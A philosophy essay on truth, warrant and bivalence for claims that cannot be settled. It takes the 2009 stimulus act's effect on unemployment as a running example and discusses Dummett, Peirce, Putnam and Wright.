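# What It Means to Be Right About Claims That Cannot Be Settled

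## What "being right" can mean when a claim cannot be settled

A claim is unsettleable if neither proof nor any evidence people can realistically obtain would decide it. Many claims in economics and politics are like this, such as the claim that a tax cut paid for itself or that another president would have started the same war. People can argue about such claims for decades without settling them, yet they still say that one side is right. Philosophers have asked what being right could mean in these cases, and statisticians have asked how much anyone can learn about an outcome that nobody saw.

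The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the stimulus law that the US Congress approved in February 2009, makes a good test case. It sent money to the states, extended unemployment benefits, paid for construction and temporarily cut taxes in the hope of softening a deep recession. The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets asked its panel of economists at leading American universities about two claims. The first, here called the unemployment claim, was that the act made the unemployment rate lower at the end of 2010 than it would have been otherwise. The second, here called the worth claim, was that the act's benefits would end up exceeding its costs, counting the taxes needed to pay for it, its effects on future spending and any other likely consequences.

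Being right about the unemployment claim means being right about a comparison between two numbers. The first is the unemployment rate in the fourth quarter of 2010, which Theodossiou and Hipple (2011) report as 9.6% in *Unemployment remains high in 2010*. The second is what the rate would have been that quarter if Congress had never passed the act, which no statistical agency collects. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Impact of ARRA Employment and Economic Output* (2011) estimated that the act reduced the rate by between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points. Three years later, the office's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* (2014) gave a wider range for that quarter, from 0.3 to 1.9 points, which would mean a rate between 9.9% and 11.5% without the act. The office had warned that new data would help only a little, because isolating the effect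 requires knowing the path the economy would have taken without the law, and "that path cannot be observed".

Counting the jobs that the money paid for does not solve this problem. Recipients reported more than 580,000 full-time-equivalent jobs for the last quarter of 2010, but the Congressional Budget Office points out that some of those people might have had work anyway. The reports also cover only about a fifth of the money and leave out any jobs that arose when the newly paid workers spent their wages.

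The claim about worth is even harder to settle. It depends on jobs and output in 2010, on taxes and debt for years afterwards, and on how to weigh the first two against the last two. Even the budgetary cost was uncertain, and the Congressional Budget Office raised its estimate from $787 billion to nearly $840 billion.

### Three senses of "right"

Someone who says "she was right about the stimulus" may mean only that what she believed is true, whatever her reasons. Bivens (2011), an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, told a congressional committee that the stimulus act had kept unemployment from nearing 12%. A year earlier, Reynolds (2010), of the Cato Institute, had estimated that the act added about two percentage points to the rate. If both views are extended to the end of 2010, they cannot both be true. Most people would add that the unemployment claim must be either true or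 false, even if no one ever finds out which. This assumes bivalence, the principle that every meaningful statement is either true or false. Philosophers dispute whether bivalence holds for claims that no possible evidence could settle.

The speaker may mean instead that her belief was warranted, which is to say that she had enough support to reasonably assert it, whether or not it was true. The traditional analysis of knowledge treats truth and justification as separate conditions, and a belief can meet either without the other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Analysis of Knowledge*). Philosophers disagree about what justification is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification*, some tie it to how likely a belief is to be true, and others to whether the person formed it responsibly. This disagreement matters more than usual for questions that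 cannot be settled, because nobody can check how often a method of forming beliefs answers them correctly.

Or the speaker may mean only that her case was better than her opponent's. This is a judgement about arguments, so it can favour one of two people who reach the same conclusion, as some critics of the stimulus did. The Joint Economic Committee Republicans' *The Unemployment Rate Is Significantly Higher Than The Administration Predicted* (2011) argues only that unemployment was higher than the administration had predicted it would be without any stimulus. The incoming administration's economists had forecast in January 2009 that the rate would be about 8.8% at the end of 2010 if Congress did nothing. But as Feyrer and Sacerdote observed in *Did the Stimulus Stimulate?* (2011), the act may have worked while underlying conditions were much worse than the forecasters thought. Reynolds offered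 a cause for the high unemployment, the extension of unemployment benefits, and cited research on its effects. His argument has a large gap because it ignores any hiring that the spending brought about, but it is still better than the comparison with a failed forecast.

Someone can easily be right in one of the three senses and not in another. Suppose that the act lowered unemployment by half a point at the end of 2010. A voter who likes the president and has read nothing about the act says that it lowered unemployment. An economist spends a year comparing states and finds that those that received more money gained no more jobs than the rest. She allows, as well as her data permit, for money spent in one state creating work in another, but these spillovers were larger than anyone had reason to expect. She concludes that the act did nothing. The voter's belief is true and the economist's is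 false, but she has the warrant and would have much the better case in a debate between them.

A person can also have the better case without having warrant for the conclusion. If two commentators both argue badly, one may argue slightly less badly than the other, but neither is entitled to the conclusion. Having the better case is also different from winning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Plato's *Theaetetus* in which a lawyer's sophistry leads a jury to a belief that happens to be true. The lawyer wins the verdict, but the jurors have been given no good reason for their true belief.

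With ordinary questions, the answers eventually separate the lucky guesser from the careful analyst, who does better over a long run. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who says that a person who accepts something without evidence and "as luck would have it" turns out to be right still falls short of knowing. On an ordinary question that luck comes to light, but a voter who guessed correctly about the stimulus will never learn that the guess was good. So the sense of "right" that people care about most is one that nobody can confidently apply to a claim that cannot be settled. Anyone credited with having been right about the stimulus is really being credited for having warrant, for having the better case, or for agreeing with whoever gives the credit.

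### Why a claim resists settlement

The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. Weinberg (1972), in *Science and Trans-Science*, gave three reasons: an answer would be too expensive, the subject matter varies too much, or the issue depends on what is valuable. Economic and political claims need slightly finer categories.

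Sometimes a claim cannot be settled because the evidence has been lost. On June 20, 1972, three days after the Watergate break-in, President Nixon talked with his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, and 18½ minutes of the recording were later erased. A claim about what Nixon said in those minutes still has a clear meaning. The National Archives invited five individuals and companies to try to recover speech from test tapes, which it had recorded on an original White House machine and erased on the machine that made the gap. The archivist decided to stop because of the results. Years later, the National Archives examined two pages of Haldeman's handwritten notes and found stray indented writing on one of them, which is about as far as anyone has got in recovering the conversation from other evidence.

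In other cases the evidence would have to come from an experiment that no one can run. Economists want to know the multiplier, the amount that a dollar of government spending adds to national output. For federal purchases under the stimulus, the Congressional Budget Office used a range as wide as 0.5 to 2.5. A clean test would give stimulus packages to some recessions at random and withhold them from others. But governments spend in response to economic conditions, and Feyrer and Sacerdote explain that this makes unbiased estimates hard to produce, because the slump affects the spending that is meant to relieve it. Expense alone can also rule out an experiment. Weinberg considered a radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that regulators had accepted for the public. If the response is linear, it would raise the mutation rate in mice by 0.5%. Confirming that directly at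 the 95% confidence level would take about eight billion mice.

Other claims concern outcomes that never occurred. The usual explanation of the 2003 Iraq war gives the central role to George W. Bush and the neoconservatives around him. Harvey (2012), in *President Al Gore and the 2003 Iraq War*, tested that explanation by asking what Gore would have done as president. He concluded that Gore "would have invaded Iraq just as President Bush did", as Dalhousie University's *Gore of War?* (2009) put it. Gore never became president, so there are no records of his administration's deliberations to check this against. The unemployment claim has the same difficulty, because it compares the real economy with one that never existed.

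Vague words can also leave a question without an answer, even when people agree on every figure. One example is whether the United States was in recession in the autumn of 2009. Burtless, writing for the Brookings Institution in 2010, noted that the economy had begun to grow again in the summer of 2009, but unemployment began to fall only late that year and private payrolls did not start to grow until early 2010. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose recession dates most American economists accept, had set the start at December 2007 and had not yet chosen an end. By choosing a date, the bureau tells people how to use the word "recession" from then on, but it is less obvious that there was already a correct date for it to discover.

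Finally, a claim may depend on a value judgment. On the worth claim, Austan Goolsbee of the University of Chicago told the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets that everything depends on how much one values avoiding a short-run collapse against the long-run costs. Ray Fair of Yale was working on the question with his own model of the economy, and asked for advice on what discount rate to apply to future unemployment. The discount rate is the rate at which a calculation shrinks later gains and losses relative to present ones, and a bigger model would not have determined which rate he should use.

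One claim can have several of these problems at once, and the worth claim has nearly all of them. Cecilia Rouse of Princeton was unsure how to interpret "effects on future spending". José Scheinkman of Columbia said the answer would depend on tax and spending policies that nobody had yet adopted. "How can anyone imagine this question is answerable," wrote Nancy Stokey of the University of Chicago, "given the current state of economic science?"

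### Unknowable in principle and unknowable in practice

Stokey's remark was about the current state of economics, which could improve. A letter to the journal *Minerva* in reply to Weinberg, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, argued that he had mixed together questions that science inherently cannot answer and questions that it cannot answer yet. A claim is unknowable in principle if no investigator could find out whether it is true, however much time, money and equipment they had. It is unknowable in practice if the obstacle is that nobody has enough of these, or ever will. The Nixon tape and the eight billion mice are both examples of the practical kind. CBS News reported that the archivist would keep the tape in the hope "that later generations can try again".

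The unemployment claim looks at first like a different matter. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes Y<sub>t</sub>(u) for the outcome that a unit u would show with some treatment and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) for its outcome without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference:

Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u)

Here the unit is the US economy, the treatment is the act, and Y is the unemployment rate in the last quarter of 2010. Y<sub>t</sub> is 9.6%, and the unemployment claim is that the difference is negative, meaning that unemployment would have been higher without the act. No one can observe both values for the same unit, whatever their budget or instruments. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

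But he stresses the word "observe". Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on never sees what would have happened if they had left the switch alone, but still has a very good idea that the room would have been dark. This inference assumes that things would have stayed as they were, which nobody can test directly but which experience with switches makes easy to accept. Where units vary too much for that assumption to hold, researchers can treat some and leave others alone to estimate an average effect over the whole group.

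The obstacles economists face for 2009 are therefore fairly ordinary. They have no second United States for comparison, and earlier episodes are a poor match because, as Feyrer and Sacerdote note, the act was much larger than anything before it and the Federal Reserve had already cut interest rates to about zero. They also lack a model of the economy that has earned the kind of trust people place in a light switch. Untestable assumptions alone don't put the answer out of reach in principle, since what we believe about the light switch depends on one too.

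Most factual disputes in economics and politics are like this, because records go missing, comparable cases are few, and experiments would be ruinous or cruel. Weinberg was more pessimistic. He thought that human variability and consciousness set basic limits on what the social sciences could predict, however mature they became, though he allowed that economics might be an exception. His doubt has some force for a claim about what one man would have decided in the White House. Questions that involve vague terms or values can remain open even when the evidence is complete. Someone with a complete record of the American economy could still wonder whether October 2009 counted as a recession, or whether the act was worth it.

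It helps to separate three questions: whether there is a fact of the matter, whether anyone can find it, and how to judge well if no one can. People often confuse them. Some infer from "we will never know" that there is no answer, which does not follow without a further argument about truth. Others are convinced that there must be an answer and so become more confident in their own, although the existence of a fact about what unemployment would have been without the act is no evidence of what that fact is. Still others conclude that one opinion is as good as another because nobody can check, but the example of the economist and the voter is enough to refute that.

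The last of the three questions is a practical one for any evaluator, meaning a person, panel or AI system that judges claims or the arguments for them. An evaluator of the unemployment claim has no answer key, unlike an examiner marking arithmetic. Institutions have long had to make decisions without one. When Weinberg wrote, an American company that wanted to build a nuclear reactor had to go before a licensing board, where opponents could cross-examine its experts about accidents too rare for anyone to have measured their odds. Weinberg recommended first answering every question that science could answer, then letting the two sides argue over the rest in front of the board, which had to reach a decision even if those questions stayed unsettled.

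## Whether a claim can be true with no possible evidence for it

A licensing board that has to decide before the science is finished usually assumes that the open questions have answers. The simplest defence of that assumption starts from a principle that hardly anyone disputes, which philosophers call the equivalence schema:

It is true that P if and only if P.

Any declarative sentence can replace P in the schema "It is true that P if and only if P." For example, it is true that the stimulus act lowered unemployment if and only if the act lowered unemployment. The right-hand side is about the act and the unemployment rate, and does not mention evidence.

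### Being right, defined without evidence

Deflationists think that this schema captures everything significant about truth. Older theories held that all truths have something in common, such as corresponding to the facts or fitting into a coherent set of beliefs. But political history makes it true that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, while physics makes it true that the earth revolves around the sun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), deflationists see nothing further that the two truths share. Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, starts from the trivial point that each proposition specifies its own condition for being true, and argues that there is nothing more to truth than this.

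The word "true" is still useful because it lets people generalise. In 1927 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey took the sentence "He is always right" to mean that, for all p, if he asserts p, then p. Being right can be defined in much the same way. A belief is right if and only if, for some p, it is the belief that p, and p. Horwich avoids this kind of definition for truth because he suspects that nobody can explain "for some p" without relying on the notion of truth. Instead, he treats the infinitely many instances of the schema as the whole theory. Evidence plays no part in either account, so on both, the voter who guessed correctly about the stimulus is right and the careful economist who concluded the opposite is wrong.

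The schema also separates truth from warrant. If it is not true that the act lowered unemployment, then the act did not lower unemployment, and so it is true that it did not. But someone who lacks warrant for saying that the act lowered unemployment may also lack warrant for saying that it did not. Wright concludes in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism* that truth is a separate standard, and objects that deflationists cannot explain what meeting it consists in. Horwich and Hartry Field agree with Wright that a warranted claim can be wrong, but reply that we use "true" here only to generalise over thoughts such as "nobody should say that snow is green if it isn't".

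The definition assumes that the claim has definite content. Suppose a sentence S is neither true nor false. Since S is not true, not-S follows from the schema. Since S is not false, not-not-S follows from the matching schema for falsity ("S is false if and only if not-S"), which contradicts the first result. A deflationist who wants to leave a sentence without a truth value must therefore either say that it expresses no proposition or change the logic. The unemployment claim seems definite enough once the speaker specifies the alternative, such as Congress passing nothing in the act's place. The worth claim is less clearly definite until someone says how to weigh jobs in 2010 against later debt.

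The schema also does not guarantee that every claim is true or false. It lets us infer "it is true that the act lowered unemployment or it is true that it did not" from "the act lowered unemployment or it did not", but it does not establish the latter statement. That statement is an instance of the law of excluded middle, "P or not-P", and philosophers disagree about whether we may assume it when no evidence could settle whether P is true.

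### Caesar's heartbeat

Realists about truth hold that a claim can be true even if no one could ever find enough evidence to recognise it. Truth of this kind is called evidence-transcendent. The standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), is "Julius Caesar's heart skipped a beat as he crossed the Rubicon." No record of his pulse survives, and it is hard to imagine a discovery that would reveal it. Realists hold that his heart either skipped a beat or did not, and that the sentence is true or false accordingly.

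Realism in this sense means accepting bivalence for every meaningful statement that is not vague. Some realists, including deflationists, dislike this definition because they take realism to be about the world, which would be as it is whatever anyone thought about it, and treat the nature of truth as a separate matter. They still reach much the same view about Caesar, which is that his heart was beating and the loss of the evidence did not change how it beat.

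### The verification principle

The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s, held that a statement that logic and definitions do not settle has factual meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Under this verification principle, a claim that failed the test would have no factual content, so it could be neither true nor false.

A. J. Ayer, who brought the principle to English readers, did not want it to rule out statements merely because nobody had checked them. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame (2011) quote his example, the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could take him there, but he knew what observations would decide the matter, so he called the claim verifiable in principle. He contrasted it with a metaphysician's remark about "the Absolute", to which he thought no observation could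 be relevant. Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna group, required even less. The introduction *Logical Positivism* explains that he asked only that verification be logically possible, whether or not anyone could build the rocket.

Most economic claims pass the test easily. Economists can describe the randomised experiment that would measure the multiplier, even though no government will run it. The unemployment claim is a little harder, because nobody can observe the same economy both with and without the act. But economists can compare states that received more money with states that received less, and that is enough if the test requires only relevant observations. A test that required conclusive verification would also exclude the laws of physics, because no finite number of observations can establish a law that covers infinitely many cases.

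The principle also lacks factual meaning by its own standard, since no observation seems to count for or against the statement that only verifiable statements have factual meaning, and people who reject that statement do not contradict themselves. Ayer later said that he intended the principle as a definition. This avoids the objection, but it also means that anyone who uses "meaningful" more broadly has made no mistake. Even if the principle could be defended, it would give no reason to think that the unemployment claim has no answer.

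### Dummett's argument from use

The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett accepted that people understand sentences about Caesar's heart, and asked what that understanding consists in. His argument about this is usually called the manifestation argument.

1. On the realist's account, to understand a sentence is to know what has to be the case for it to be true, whether or not anyone could tell that it is the case.
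2. Meaning is public. Whatever a speaker knows in knowing what a sentence means must be able to show in how she uses it. Dummett compared words to chess pieces, whose powers consist entirely in their role in the game.
3. For sentences that people can check, the realist's account meets this demand. A speaker shows that she knows what would make "that is salty" true by tasting the food and agreeing or disagreeing.
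4. For other sentences she has no such ability. Shahmir and HosseinKhani (2018), in *The Manifestation Challenge*, give the example "Cyrus the Great smiled before his death", supposing that he died alone. A speaker can weigh evidence about Cyrus and draw inferences from the sentence, but in doing so she responds only to things that she can detect.
5. So nothing in her use of the sentence shows that she grasps a condition that could hold beyond all possible detection, and her understanding cannot consist in grasping one.
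6. It must consist in something that does show, such as knowing what would count as adequate evidence for asserting the sentence. An account of truth that fits this understanding has to tie truth to the existence of such evidence.

Dummett also argued from how children learn language. They learn it from adults who are themselves responding to what they can detect, so it is hard to see how a child could acquire the idea of a condition that no one can detect.

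In *The challenge for realism*, Weiss (2002) applies the argument to bivalence, the principle that every sentence is true or false. If the principle holds, something in how speakers understand sentences must justify asserting it. For sentences that can be checked, the justification is speakers' ability to recognise them as true or false. Weiss asks what could justify the principle for sentences that cannot be checked.

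### Jones, who never faced danger

Dummett's 1959 article "Truth" contains his best-known example. Jones has died without ever facing danger, and someone says that he was brave. People learn the word "brave" by seeing how others behave under threat, so the claim seems to mean that Jones would have acted bravely if he had faced danger. "Jones was not brave" seems to mean that he would not have. Nothing Jones did is evidence for either claim.

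Many people feel that there must still be an answer. They say a brave act results from being a brave person, and is only evidence of a trait that was already there. Florida State University's *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"* contrasts this view with that of a behaviourist, who thinks that statements about character are only statements about behaviour. For the behaviourist, it was neither true nor false that Jones was brave, because the relevant behaviour never took place. But in Dummett's example, anyone who insists on an answer seems to need a trait that Jones had all his life without its affecting anything he did, and then has to explain how speakers came to mean that by "brave".

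Ask Philosopher's *Challenging the law of excluded middle* (2016) argues that "Jones was not brave", if it means that he was disposed to act unbravely, is not the full negation of "Jones was brave". The full negation also covers the possibility that he had no disposition either way. On this reading, "Jones was brave or it is not the case that he was" seems safe even if nothing about him settled how he would have acted, because then it is not the case that he was brave. This answers the behaviourist's objection to the law of excluded middle but is a weaker reply to Dummett, because it may be just as impossible to detect whether Jones had the disposition at all.

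### What Dummett concluded

Dummett denied that there is a gap between truth and falsity, which is where the behaviourist places the claim about Jones. Ask Philosopher's *Michael Dummett's 'Truth'* (2017) explains that he took truth to be what people aim at, so a statement about someone who does not exist, for example, fails to achieve that aim and is false. Calling a claim neither true nor false also leads to the contradiction derived above.

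Dummett held that when nothing guarantees that evidence exists for or against a claim, people lose the right to assert that the claim is either true or false, but this does not entitle them to deny that it is one or the other. He modeled this view on that of the intuitionists, a school of mathematicians who held that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it.

The difference shows in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A mathematician in 1928 wants to know whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can ever be rational. She considers √2<sup>√2</sup>. If it is rational, she has her example. If it is irrational, she can raise it to the power √2 again, and

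(√2<sup>√2</sup>)<sup>√2</sup> = √2<sup>2</sup> = 2,

which is rational, so she has an example either way. The proof works only if √2<sup>√2</sup> is either rational or irrational, and in 1928 she could not prove which. An intuitionist would have declined to assume it. But an intuitionist who had gone further and declared that there was no answer would have been embarrassed in 1934, when Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved a theorem from which it follows that the number is irrational.

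The same caution applies to ordinary arguments about policy. Bivens credited the stimulus with lowering unemployment, while Reynolds blamed it for raising unemployment. Suppose we extend both views to the end of 2010. If the act lowered unemployment, Reynolds is wrong, and if it did not, Bivens is wrong. A realist concludes that one or the other is wrong. Someone who follows Dummett and uses intuitionistic logic can agree that they are not both right, but she cannot assert that one or the other is wrong without some additional ground, such as evidence against one of them.

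### Replies to Dummett

John McDowell answered the argument in 1981 by attacking its fourth step. He pointed out that when we say what someone asserts with a sentence, we already say what would make the sentence true. A competent speaker who says "John was brave" asserts that John was brave, and in doing so openly shows that she knows what would make the sentence true. If nobody can decide whether it is true, she has shown that she knows a condition that she may be unable to recognise even when it holds. McDowell thought this was all the realism anyone needed.

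Wright accepted the link between assertion and truth but not the conclusion. The realist has to show that a sentence can be true undetectably, and Wright objected that McDowell had confused this with the sentence's lacking a decision procedure. Shahmir and HosseinKhani defend McDowell on the ground that ordinary speakers need to know how to use "John was brave", and that nobody should expect them to have a view about whether a claim can be true with no possible evidence for it. That seems fair to ordinary speakers, but the philosopher describing them does hold that this is possible and still has to defend it. McDowell's reply shows that a person can know what it would take for an undecidable claim to be true, but not that the claim must be true or false. Wright admitted that he had no general proof that realists could not meet the challenge.

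Other realists think Dummett reverses the relation between evidence and understanding. According to an argument in the symposium *Truth-Conditions and Criteria* (1976), scientists can see certain observations as tests of a universal law only because they already grasp what it would mean for the law to be true. Economists look like a good example. They treat a comparison between states as evidence about the stimulus because they know what the unemployment claim means, and they rely on the same knowledge when they reject a comparison as misleading. People also work out the meaning of new sentences from words they already know, so someone who learned "heart" and "skipped a beat" from cases she could check has what she needs to understand the sentence about Caesar.

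Dummett admitted that the realist picture was by far the more intuitive one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* describes a thought experiment he used against it. Suppose that overnight everything yellow turned orange and everything orange turned yellow, and everyone's perception changed to match, so nobody noticed. If meanings had stayed the same, many statements about colour would now be false but would serve every purpose as well as before. Dummett thought truth would then have lost its connection with the point of making assertions. A realist can reply that this possibility is strange and remote, and that in ordinary life false beliefs about colours get people into trouble.

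Some replies draw on psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which day-old chicks became attached to an object whose middle was hidden. The next day, given a choice between a version with its ends joined and one with a gap, they approached the joined one. Four-month-old infants also seem to represent partly hidden objects as continuing behind the barrier. These findings suggest that thinking about things out of view does not require language. They are not enough for a realist, because someone could always remove the barrier and look. Other studies bear more directly on Dummett's second step. People who get a logical problem wrong often show signs of having registered the rule they break, including lower confidence and more activity in a brain area associated with detecting conflict. If they did register the rule, what people say may not fully show what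 they grasp.

The last reply is that the argument conflicts with both ordinary judgment and the practice of mathematics and science. People readily agree that the number of dinosaurs that ever lived was either odd or even, and mathematicians and scientists rely on classical logic, including the law of excluded middle. Dummett's followers answer that people apply the notion of truth to cases where it does not belong. But then they have to explain why mathematics and science have succeeded so well while relying on a mistake, and be ready to revise much of both. An argument whose second step is open to doubt is a weak reason for such large revisions.

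### The stimulus on each view

A realist holds that the act's effect on unemployment at the end of 2010 had a definite size, at least once it is clear what the act is being compared with. The Congressional Budget Office's 2014 range of 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points reflects how little anyone knows about that size, and realism does not narrow the range.

A follower of Dummett can still say that the act lowered unemployment. She needs adequate evidence rather than proof, and every estimate in the Congressional Budget Office's range shows a reduction. If she judges the models behind the range good enough, she may assert the claim and call it true. If she thinks economics cannot answer the question, as Stokey thought about the worth claim, she will assert neither the claim nor its denial. She differs from the realist most clearly on whether the act lowered unemployment by more than one point,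 because the range includes values above and below one. The realist says that the effect either was or was not more than a point, while Dummett's follower sees no warrant for saying even that.

Dummett softened his view for claims about the past because he did not want to conclude that an event stops having happened when its last witness dies. In his Gifford lectures of 1996 and 1997, he held that a proposition is true if and only if people are or were in a position to establish it. In the Dewey lectures of 2002, he required only that a well-placed observer could have established it, whether or not there was one. Under the later version, the question of whether Caesar's heart missed a beat has an answer again, since a doctor with a finger on his wrist could have felt it. Under either version, claims about the words on Nixon's tape can be true, because Haldeman was in the room to hear them.

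This concession helps the unemployment claim much less. An observer in the last quarter of 2010 could have counted everyone who was out of work, but nobody, however well placed, could have observed the same quarter without the act. Realists also need to explain what makes a claim about the economy without the act true, since that economy never existed, whereas Caesar's heart did exist and either skipped a beat or didn't.

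## Truth defined as what ideal inquiry would support

Anyone who accepts Dummett's case for tying truth to evidence has to say whose evidence counts. Hoffmann, in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, notes that people in the year 1050 may have had good warrant for the false claim that the sun goes round the earth. An epistemic theory of truth, which defines truth by what people can know, verify or justify, therefore has to appeal to better evidence than people have at the time. Charles Sanders Peirce, Hilary Putnam and Crispin Wright each understood "better" differently.

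### Peirce, Putnam and Wright

Peirce, an American pragmatist, defined the truth in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He had in mind cases like the speed of light, which one investigator measures from the transits of Venus and another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Their results differ at first but move closer together as each improves his method. On this definition, lasting consensus alone does not make an opinion true. Peirce allowed that everyone might accept some arbitrary claim until the human race died out, but he thought that a later species that investigated properly would still arrive at the true opinion.

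Philosophers now usually drop the idea of fate. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, states the modern version like this:

P is true if and only if people would believe P if they appraised it under conditions U.

Here U is an ideal limit of inquiry, at which investigators have all the relevant information, though they may never reach it. On this definition, Bivens is right that the act lowered unemployment if economists who pursued the question to that limit would agree with him.

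Peirce himself might have answered differently. In the same essay he imagines a diamond that forms inside a cushion of cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and asks whether it would be false to call it soft. He answers that what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is "not a question of fact", only a question of how best to arrange the facts. The unemployment claim is about circumstances that never arose, so on this view economists could at most converge on the most convenient way to describe 2010. People who argue about the stimulus think they are arguing about more than that. Someone who agrees with them can still adopt Peirce's definition of truth without his view of the diamond.

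Putnam wrote in 1981 that we call a statement true if it would be justified under ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to the absence of friction, because we can never fully achieve them or even be certain that we have come close. Many readers took him to mean that one situation was ideal for every question, but in 1990 he said he had never thought so. The best way to judge whether there is a chair in his study is to be there, in good light and with a clear head, and look. Other statements call for other situations, and some of these exclude each other. For example, nobody can observe 2010 both with the act and without it.

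For the unemployment claim, very good conditions might include complete payroll records, a long series of similar slumps in which only some governments passed a stimulus, and a model that had predicted how all of them turned out. Bivens would be right if people in those conditions would believe him. The conditions have to be described specifically because, as Wright points out, if "good enough conditions" just means whatever it takes to get the answer right, even the most extreme realist can accept the definition.

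Putnam had given up the definition by the early 1990s. He said that "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe" may well be true even if nobody can ever establish it for certain, and that if it is true, it is true simply because she killed them. We understand the sentence because we can conceive of things that we cannot verify. Likewise, if Bivens is right, it is simply because the act lowered unemployment.

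Wright asks whether a claim's support would last, instead of imagining investigators with perfect or very good information, as Peirce and Putnam did. He thinks they idealised the wrong thing. A claim is superassertible if some obtainable body of information warrants it and would still warrant it however much people added to that information or improved it. This definition does not require inquiry to reach an end.

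The Congressional Budget Office's estimates show how a claim can fail this test. Someone who trusted the 2011 range had warrant for saying that the act lowered the rate by at least half a point. They lost that warrant in 2014, when the office moved the bottom of the range from 0.7 points to 0.3. The weaker claim that the act lowered the rate at all was still warranted after the revision, but to be superassertible it would have to stay warranted through every other revision that obtainable evidence could bring.

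Wright (1996), in *Response to Commentators*, limits "obtainable" evidence to the information that this world, as it actually is, would supply to a suitably receptive investigator. He also denies ever arguing that truth is superassertibility in every subject. It might be superassertibility in ethics, where the truth could be whatever survives the most careful and well-informed argument. He calls statements about the past one of the hardest areas for this kind of view, and the unemployment claim is about the past.

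### Lost traces

Peirce considered the objection that history is full of small facts nobody will ever recover. He replied that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that any clear question would stay unanswered if investigation went far enough. Until shortly before he wrote, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of, and he asked who could say what ten thousand more years of science would bring.

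Starlight carried information about the stars all along, and people only had to learn to read it. Their success is a good reason not to give up on a question too early. But if no trace of Nixon's words survives on the erased tape or anywhere else, no amount of work on the tape will recover them.

Wright handles claims whose evidence has been lost by placing the observer at the time of the event. The best position for judging what Lizzie Borden did might be that of a witness, or of Borden herself, and it does not matter that nobody can occupy it today. This resembles Dummett's late concession about well-placed observers, and it helps just as little with the unemployment claim.

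Wright's reply to another of Putnam's examples is more useful here. Putnam said that "there are no intelligent extraterrestrials" might be true even if nobody could verify it in principle. Wright answers that people could judge the claim well without searching the universe if they thoroughly understood how intelligent life arises and how matter is distributed. Economists could likewise judge the unemployment claim if they thoroughly understood how economies respond to public spending. The idea fails if no such understanding is possible, or if economists could have it and still be justified in believing something false, which realists think can happen.

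Hoffmann argues for the realist side with the example of a black hole in our galaxy. It contains a certain amount of a certain kind of matter, but because nothing escapes from it, we could never find out how much. Wright regards such objections as question-begging, because calling the claim true already assumes a notion of truth that does not depend on evidence. Hoffmann replies that being able to conceive of such truths is some evidence, though not proof, that they are possible. Timothy Kenyon has defended superassertibility against such criticism, but Tomassi, in *Truth, warrant and superassertibility*, observes that the success of this defence depends on a realist notion of absolute warrant. Wright, however, had built his account on warrant that further evidence can overturn.

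Lost evidence also causes a logical problem. Suppose ideal inquiry would justify neither the unemployment claim nor its denial. By Peirce's definition or Putnam's, it is not true that the act lowered unemployment. By the equivalence schema, it is then true that the act did not lower unemployment. But by the same definitions, the denial can be true only if ideal inquiry would justify it, and we have supposed it would not.

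Wright avoids the problem by no longer assuming that evidence for a claim either is or is not available. He can then accept that if no evidence is available for a claim, evidence is available for its negation, without accepting that there must be evidence for one or the other. He also accepts that grounds for thinking that nobody could ever warrant a claim are grounds for denying it. This principle is hard to apply to the stimulus, because an economist may have good reason to think that nobody could ever warrant the claim that the act lowered unemployment, and equally good reason to think the same of its denial. On Wright's view, she would then have grounds for denying both.

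### Inquiry that changes its subject

The statement "conditions for inquiry will never be ideal" is probably true. But according to Peirce's definition, it is true only if people in ideal conditions would believe it, and they would have to be badly confused to do so. The definition goes wrong because carrying out the ideal inquiry would make the statement false.

The same thing could happen with an economic statistic. Suppose an ideal count of the unemployed in late 2010 needed an interviewer at every door. The government would have had to hire a great many people, and the unemployment rate would have fallen. The ideal investigators would have correctly reported this lower rate instead of the actual 9.6%.

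Alvin Plantinga drew an even stranger consequence from such definitions. Let Q be the statement that conditions for inquiry are ideal, and suppose the definition holds necessarily, as a definition of truth should.

1. Suppose that Q could be true without the ideal inquirers believing Q.
2. In that situation Q would be true but would fail the definition, which is impossible.
3. So, necessarily, if Q is true, the ideal inquirers believe it.
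4. It follows that if conditions were ideal, the inquirers would believe Q.
5. But this is exactly what the definition requires for Q to be true. So conditions for inquiry are already ideal.

Wright shows that Putnam's more local conditions may not avoid the problem, since good conditions for judging whether there is a chair in the study may also be good for judging whether those conditions hold. He therefore suggests the weaker principle that if people were to appraise P in good enough conditions, P would be true if and only if they believed it. This handles the interviewers correctly, because it links belief to what the unemployment rate would be if they were all at work. But as Wright acknowledges, the principle no longer defines truth, because it links truth to belief only in good enough conditions, and nobody judging the stimulus is in them.

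### Tests that can fail when done perfectly

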